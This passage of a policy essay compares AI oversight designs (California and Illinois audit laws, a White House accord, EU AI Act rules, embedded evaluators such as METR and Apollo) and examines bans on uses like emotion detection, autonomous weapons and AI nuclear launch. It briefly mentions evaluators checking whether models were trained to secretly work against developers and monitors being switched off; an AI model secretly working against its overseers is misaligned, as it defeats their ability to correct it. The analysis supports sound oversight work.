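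### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these auditors, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

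Under SB 813, developers choose whether to hire a verifier, and verifiers have no power to stop a release. The bill's clearest legal effect is in lawsuits against developers for harm, where an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the original bill would have let private bodies certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A later draft would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.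 Legislators removed the commission too. Under the final law, would-be verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they qualify.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. California has no such requirement, so a company with something to hide can skip the audit there. Dean Ball, who opposes a full licensing system for AI, supports audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans. He points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that people trust Walmart's accounts because auditors check them, and that no equivalent exists for safety plans. Such an audit can catch a developer that doesn't follow its plan, but it won't improve a weak plan.

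### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The promises are voluntary, and Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

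The outside auditor would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it planned to monitor only half of its agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring was operating as intended.

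Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree standards among themselves. Outsiders will therefore check compliance with standards that the developers set. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

### How Europe divides the work

European legislators set basic duties for developers in the AI Act but left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from hundreds of participants, including AI companies. The European Commission approved it in 2025.

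Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it meets its legal duties. The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They aren't binding either, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that they matter because the Commission alone enforces the rules for AI models.

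The Act also provides for technical standards from private European organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission recognises a standard, the law presumes that a company following it has met the duties it covers. Much of the expertise on these organisations' committees comes from industry, so moving from the code to technical standards could give developers more influence over the details.

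The Commission's AI Office can request documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can alert it to dangerous models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine model developers, who can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

Of the arrangements already in force, the EU's takes the most power away from developers. But developers still carry out most of the testing, and a regulator that relies on their documents may not know what to ask for. The EU's AI Office is also responsible for supporting Europe's AI industry. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it had a similar combination of duties, both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

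### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. Some safety information is too useful to criminals or competitors to publish, so Anthropic wants outsiders to study it and share their conclusions.

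Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will usually try to share design details when the stakes justify it.

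Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. But it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

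In September, Amodei said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and by 8 October its position seemed to have softened.

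OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test OpenAI's claims about its models, such as the claim that training did not reward the models for secretly working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

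Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's claim. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

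Access to a developer's internal information gives evaluators much better evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research earlier in 2026, it received a draft of an internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The assessment relied heavily on unpublished evidence, so an ordinary reader could not have checked it.

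None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could warn Anthropic's managers and publish its conclusion, but the managers would decide what to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

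The table compares the main designs, with FINRA included for reference.

| Design | Who pays | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can block | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokers | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA inspects brokers | FINRA can suspend or expel brokers | SEC, then federal courts |
| Hassabis's body | Mostly developers | The body, at first consulting developers | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The body, once passing is compulsory | Not specified |
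| Anthropic's October draft bill | Developers may pay evaluators | Developers, in their own frameworks | Evaluators | Commerce Department, with a court order | Courts |
| California's SB 813 | Developers may pay verifiers | Verifiers propose methods, and the state decides who qualifies | Verifiers, if a developer hires one | Nobody | No blocking decision to appeal |
| White House Accord | Not specified | The companies | Company staff and an outside evaluator | The company | Nobody |
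| EU rules for AI models | Public funds for the AI Office; developers for their own tests | Legislators, then independent experts or standards bodies | Developers, with the AI Office able to test | European Commission | EU courts |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | METR chooses its methods | METR | Anthropic | Nobody |

### When an auditor has only a few clients

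SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. But a developer that receives an unfavorable report can still hire a different verifier the next year.

Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps the other *n* − 1. If it hides the problem, it keeps all *n*, unless the state discovers what happened and bans it, in which case it loses them all. When *d* is the probability of discovery, the auditor expects to keep (1 − *d*)*n* clients by hiding the problem. Honesty therefore pays only if

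*n* − 1 > (1 − *d*)*n*, or *d* > 1/*n*.

An auditor with 20 clients has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of discovery is above 5%. With four clients, the chance must be above 25%. An auditor with one client has no such reason, however likely discovery is. Fines, lawsuits and professional pride also discourage lying in practice, but frontier AI has so few developers that fear of losing other business may not deter a dishonest auditor.

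Gujarat's reforms, which stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, solved much of this problem. California could increase *d* by requiring repeat tests, without changing who pays. SB 813 requires the agency to prepare for misconduct but doesn't require it to repeat any tests.

### When only developers have the expertise

SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have some reason to expose one another's weak tests, but they may all oppose a test that none of their models would pass.

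An outside body can't avoid this by copying existing methods, because many of the methods it needs don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed an OpenAI proposal for frontier AI legislation and found that it specified the limits on state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress passed such a law now, officials would probably have to ask developers to supply many of the missing details.

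Europe's way of drafting its code is better than letting companies agree on a standard themselves, because the experts who led the drafting could hear developers' objections and still overrule them. Hassabis's held-out tests would go further by keeping the final questions secret from the companies, but the body he proposes would first need staff who could write them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors could develop some of this skill, so the system would not depend entirely on government experts.

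If a committee has no independent member who can judge a technical claim, it could at least require the developer to publish the evidence and let a rival team repeat the test. If neither is possible, the committee should record that it is relying on the developer's word.

### When the developer can withdraw access

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it avoids one kind of dependence on developers. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It still needs developers to give it access and, often, computing power. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to an article reproduced in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the attackers, and that model might have overlooked the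 same kinds of behaviour.

Free credits don't show that METR softened its conclusions, and its report was damaging to OpenAI. The problem is that an evaluator may be able to do little if a company refuses to help. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains that evaluators investigating one incident got only six days, and that no government required even that. An evaluator who criticises a company may also wonder whether the company will invite it back.

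Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A law could require evaluators to meet strict security rules and forbid developers to remove them without a regulator's consent. A shared fund could pay for evaluators' computing. Amodei's November principles include embedded evaluators, but no American law yet guarantees them a place inside a frontier developer.

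### Why independent bodies can still be lenient or strict

An independent body's rules can matter as much as its members. Imagine five experts who have no ties to any developer. Each has a 60% chance of voting to block a dangerous model and a 20% chance of mistakenly voting to block a safe one. If they vote independently, the voting rule has a large effect:

| Votes needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
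|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 67% |
| Three | 68% | 6% |
| Five | 8% | Almost none |

Real experts would agree more often because they read the same evidence, so the differences would be smaller. Still, the same five people could block almost every model or approve almost every one. Someone who wants dangerous models kept off the market can't tell which to expect just from knowing that the experts are independent.

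Deadlines also require a default for when testing is unfinished. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could release its model after 30 days even if the testers hadn't reached a conclusion. Once passing became compulsory, an unfinished test would keep the model off the American market. The Commission's powers work more like the voluntary stage, since a developer in Europe can release a model without approval unless the Commission intervenes.

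Appeals raise the same issue. Keeping a blocked model off the market until a court decides could cause the developer of a safe model to lose months in a fast-moving industry, while allowing its release in the meantime could let a dangerous model do harm before the hearing. Congress could shorten the wait by setting a deadline for the court, but it would still have to decide whether the model can be released during the appeal.

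## Which uses should be banned however good the safeguards?

A domain ban prohibits a particular use of AI even if a regulator's tests show that the model is safe enough. The European Union, Illinois and California have all enacted such bans, though some of them depend partly on safeguards.

### What a ban can forbid

A law can forbid a use, a capability or a whole class of systems. For fake sexual images, a use ban would forbid making such an image of a real person without their consent. A capability ban would forbid any model that could make one, even if nobody asked it to. A class ban might forbid all realistic image generators, much as the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid all superintelligence.

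Bans on particular uses leave most of the technology unrestricted, but officials often discover a violation only after the harm. A ban on a capability lets them test a model before it does harm, but it also outlaws harmless work that needs the same capability. European legislators considered this choice when they banned AI-generated intimate images. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate or alter images.

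Capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk, as Raman and colleagues put it. Their first draft covered only dangerous capabilities that malicious people might use. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination, which can come from using an ordinary model in the wrong setting.

### Four reasons that survive good safeguards

Some uses of AI are wrong even when the system works as intended. Better engineering makes fake nudes more realistic, for example, which does their victims more harm.

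The objection to other uses, such as letting AI decide whom to fire, is that nobody would be answerable for the decision. Someone who loses a job can reasonably expect the decision to come from a person who can listen to an explanation, change their mind and take the blame. Software can't take the blame, however accurate it is. This objection doesn't rule out using AI to advise the person who decides.

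A third reason to ban a use is that even one failure would be intolerable. A perfect safeguard would remove this objection, but no number of passed tests can show that a safeguard is perfect.

Finally, a ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires judgment. Suppose an inspector needs one day to check whether a company uses an emotion detector and 20 days to check whether it uses the detector fairly. In 200 working days, the inspector could check 200 companies under a ban but only ten under a fairness rule. A ban also stops some companies that were doing no harm, so this argument is strongest when harmless uses are rare or have little value.

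### What the enacted bans forbid

| Ban | What it forbids | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, emotions | Using AI to infer emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety purposes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Wrong even when it works |
| EU, sexual images | Using AI to make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Some medical uses; police work and safety testing | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Wrong even when it works |
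| Illinois, therapy | AI therapy without a licensed professional in charge | Office work, self-help materials, peer support, religious counselling | $10,000 per violation | A person must be answerable |
| California, dismissals | Firing or disciplining employees solely on a system's output | Some union agreements; some federal defence and aircraft work | $500 per violation, and courts may add damages | A person must be answerable |

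#### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans ten practices, including scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage to build a facial recognition database, predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Violations carry the highest fines in the Act.

The online guide *Chapter II* describes the practices banned by the EU AI Act as illegal "whatever safeguards are applied", which is true of some of them. The ban on face scraping has no harm threshold or balancing test, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* explains, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its database does more good than harm. But the ban on subliminal manipulation applies only if the technique distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant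 harm. An inspector has to prove all of that, so enforcing this ban requires judgement in each case.

The original eight bans have applied since February 2025, but according to a review published by the Council of the EU, the rules for enforcing them would start only in August 2026, and member states were still choosing the enforcement authorities. It is therefore too early to tell how well the bans deter violations.

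#### Intimate images

The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material.

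For users, the law bans using an AI system in order to make such material, even if the system itself is legal. The ban doesn't cover accidental results, cartoons, changes to the background of an existing picture, or medical images.

Companies may never sell a system intended to make the forbidden material. A general image generator is illegal only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters, refusal training and a way to act on reports of misuse. These safeguards are judged against the state of the art and must sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse, but they don't have to eliminate it, so a company with adequate safeguards can sell a model that occasionally produces an illegal image.

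This seems a sensible compromise. A ban on every model that could make such an image would cover most image generators, while a ban that applied only to users would leave victims to pursue thousands of anonymous people. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, supported adding the ban but warned that it must not reach legitimate uses. The many exclusions in the final text address much of that concern, though lawyers will dispute what "reasonable and adequate" means.

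#### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois restricted therapy to licensed professionals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars these professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may schedule appointments and keep notes, but a client must agree in writing before AI helps with a recorded session.

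The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers. If quality were the only concern, a chatbot that proved as good as a therapist should be able to qualify, but the Act provides no way for software to do so. The ban makes more sense if clients are owed a professional who can lose a licence for bad treatment. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that the Act also aimed to protect therapists' jobs. Therapists therefore have a commercial reason to support the ban, whatever its benefits for patients.

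#### Dismissals in California

From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. If an employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee so in writing. If that person can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it.

According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, justified it by saying that such systems make errors and show bias, and that AI must remain a tool that humans control. Only the second reason would still apply to a system that never made a mistake.

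It is less certain how much the human reviewer adds. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the reviewer check a decision against the same data the system used. If a faulty tracker recorded a driver as absent, the reviewer may read the same false record. The law also sets no minimum time for a review, so a manager could review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, spending less than two and a half minutes on each. The written notice is a better protection, because it gives the employee someone to contact and a right to a description of the data.

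Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The final version left out contractors, so it did nothing for gig workers, whose apps often manage them automatically.

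### Autonomous weapons and the ban on blinding lasers

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, so rules on autonomous weapons have to come from national policies or treaties. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Activists say armed drones have already done this in a few conflicts, though not yet widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

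The latest UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but did not agree to make it legally binding. An expert group will recommend its legal form. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

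Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, had supported negotiations. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now want governments to prepare for a process outside the convention.

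The same convention produced a successful ban in 1995. Several armies had worked on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and the Red Cross campaigned against them before any army had used them widely. A new protocol prohibited laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, as well as their transfer. It allows lasers that guide bombs or disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. The United States cancelled a portable laser weapon in the month the protocol was adopted, but did not join the protocol until 2009.

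Armies have made very little known use of blinding lasers since. The protocol is probably part of the reason, but the weapon was also easy to give up because soldiers already had rifles to stop an enemy. Autonomous weapons offer armies much more. A drone that chooses its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that gives up such drones may lose an advantage that rifles can't replace.

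The laser protocol suggests a way to write a ban. It defines the forbidden weapon by what its makers designed it to do, so it didn't have to outlaw lasers in general. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes something similar for autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that are unpredictable or directly target people and restrictions on the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal, but a drone designed to attack vehicles might be hard to classify when people are inside them.

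### Nuclear launch

The main argument for keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions is the harm a single failure could do. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states gave the decision to a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 4.4%.

People make mistakes too, so this figure doesn't show that they would be safer on their own. The better argument is that a person provides a second check. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that a few American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. If a machine raises a false alarm once in 10,000 years and an officer would independently believe one false alarm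 in 100, a mistaken launch happens once in a million years. But that benefit disappears if officers learn to believe whatever the machine reports.

Governments have accepted that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they have not made this a treaty. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, whereas the 2024 agreement between China and the United States covers only the decision itself. Including "informing" matters because a president who has ten minutes to decide, and only an AI system's summary of the evidence, may control the decision only formally.

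A ban on machines launching missiles would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but no country will let a rival read its launch software. The ban would therefore be much harder to enforce than one on emotion detectors in offices. Still, governments have a strong interest in obeying it even without inspections, since a machine that launched by mistake would bring retaliation on its own country.

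### AI that designs weapons

The Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, Common Dreams reports. For biological weapons, such a ban adds less than it might appear to, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop them by any method, and American law makes doing so a crime punishable by life in prison. An additional charge for using AI is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to start a pandemic.

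A duty on developers could do more, because they can refuse a request before anyone makes a weapon. But developers would meet that duty with filters, monitoring and limits on access, so the law would again depend on safeguards. The alternative, the bill's separate ban on models that can help design such weapons, would also stop honest researchers from using those models to work out how a virus might evade a vaccine. A possible compromise is to let licensed laboratories use such models at secure sites, although this would replace the absolute ban with a licensing system.

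A ban on using AI to help design nuclear weapons has to specify whether it covers the government's own laboratories, which design and maintain warheads with the help of computer simulations. Exempting them would be consistent with the aim of stopping terrorists, but not with the view that machines should never help design such weapons.

### A perfectly accurate emotion detector at work

Today's detectors are often wrong, which makes it easy to oppose them without deciding whether accurate ones would also be objectionable. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees are secretly angry with their manager. A detector that is right 90% of the time, for angry and contented people alike, would flag 18 of them along with 98 people who aren't angry, so about five in six flags would be false.

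A perfect detector would flag exactly the 20. It would no longer be unfair to the other 98, but it would leave the 20 worse off, because they could no longer keep their feelings to themselves. Accuracy would also make the detector more useful for intimidation, since an employer could find out who resented a pay cut before anyone had complained, or who would probably vote for a union.

Consent doesn't easily solve the problem, because an employee who refuses may worry about losing the job. This is an objection to the employer having the information, so it would not justify banning a device that warned a nurse, and no one else, that she was close to burning out.

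Lawmakers differ on when AI may be used to detect emotions. The EU's ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, has an exception for medical or safety reasons. Illinois, by contrast, forbids professionals to let AI detect emotions in therapy, where an accurate detector might help most. California will ban emotion detectors at work from 1 January 2027. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the practices covered by an earlier version of the bill invasive and scientifically questionable. Even a perfect detector would still be invasive, so there would still be a good reason for the ban.

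### A weapon that spares more civilians than soldiers do

The case for banning an accurate autonomous weapon is harder to make, because a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they don't feel fear or want revenge. Suppose soldiers kill 60 civilians in every 1,000 strikes and an autonomous weapon kills 30. If the number of strikes stays the same, banning the weapon results in 30 more civilian deaths per 1,000 strikes.

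Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing a person because of a calculation that no human considered is an insult to human dignity. But a villager near the fighting might well accept that insult if using the machines halved the villager's chance of being killed. Anyone who defends a ban on grounds of dignity has to explain why the villager should bear the extra risk, which is hard when the dignity at stake is the villager's own.

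The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if a weapon makes its own choices and kills the wrong people, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. A government could respond by making the commander answer for every autonomous strike, as a ship's captain answers for the ship. That would be harsh on a commander who could not have foreseen the mistake, but it would give the victims someone to hold responsible. Sparrow's argument therefore supports strict rules for commanders more clearly than it supports a complete ban.

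The other two reasons are stronger. A frightened soldier usually endangers the people nearby, whereas a fault in shared software could make thousands of drones attack the wrong people on the same day. A good average over 1,000 strikes could hide that danger. The weapon might also lead to more strikes, because sending a drone doesn't risk a soldier's life. If it halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army more than doubles the number of strikes, more civilians die in total.

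Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the weapon spares civilians, because the army would hold the records and choose which strikes to count. A government that permitted only humane autonomous weapons would have to trust its enemies' figures. This is the strongest argument for a complete ban, but it depends on enforcement. If the ban were obeyed only by countries that would have used the weapon carefully, it could leave civilians worse off.

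### Objections to domain bans

Critics of Article 5 complain that its exceptions are broad enough to defeat its rules. AlgorithmWatch points out that a ban on using biometric data to guess people's race, politics or religion doesn't apply to law enforcement, and that police may still run facial recognition on recordings after the event. California's ban on emotion detection has a similar weakness. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the text, which exempts surveillance tools that "ensure safety", so an employer could argue that it permits an emotion detector meant to prevent violence. The committee's analysis describes a narrower exception, for safety tools that make no inferences about emotions, but the final text omits that condition.

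Exceptions weaken a ban most when the people who benefit from them decide whether they apply. For example, almost any employer can describe monitoring as a safety measure. By contrast, the EU's medical exception for intimate images is difficult to abuse because it requires a medical professional and a patient. Vague limits cause the same problem as broad exceptions. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the state's dismissal law never defines "primarily relies". An employer that relies heavily on a score may therefore claim that it was only one factor.

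Bans on particular uses are also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same chatbot can write a poem, comfort a grieving person and draft a dismissal letter. The Illinois law deals with this by regulating anyone who offers therapy to the public. A general chatbot that makes no such offer may fall outside the law, even if thousands of people in Illinois talk to it about their depression. The state could therefore block specialised products with clinical safeguards while people continue to use general ones without them. A ban on a use works better when the user is an employer, a police force or an army, which an inspector can identify, than when the user is a private individual.

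Some bans also give up benefits. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, depression improved more among people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, than among people on a waiting list. This suggests that a ban would deny help to some people who can't find or afford a therapist. The trial doesn't show that chatbots can replace therapists, because a waiting list is a weak comparison and the researchers watched the conversations for signs of danger. Illinois could preserve some of the benefit by letting a therapist supervise a chatbot and take responsibility for what it tells clients.

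Regular reviews can help when a use is banned because there is little good evidence that it works well. The EU already has to review the list of banned practices in Article 5 of its AI Act. Reviews are less useful when the objection is moral. For example, no trial result could show that it is acceptable to make sexual images of someone without their consent.

The last objection is that a banned use will move elsewhere. Whether it can depends on how far the activity can get from the people it affects. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers companies that sell into the EU wherever they are based. However, an anonymous website that makes fake nudes can ignore a fine more easily than a large developer can. A Californian employer has fewer ways to avoid a ban, because hosting its software abroad doesn't move its employees out of California.

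Bans on weapons are the hardest to sustain when some countries refuse to join. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which governments negotiated outside the usual UN forum after consensus talks had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban held for decades and greatly reduced the trade in mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty. Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the five countries thought it might invade them.
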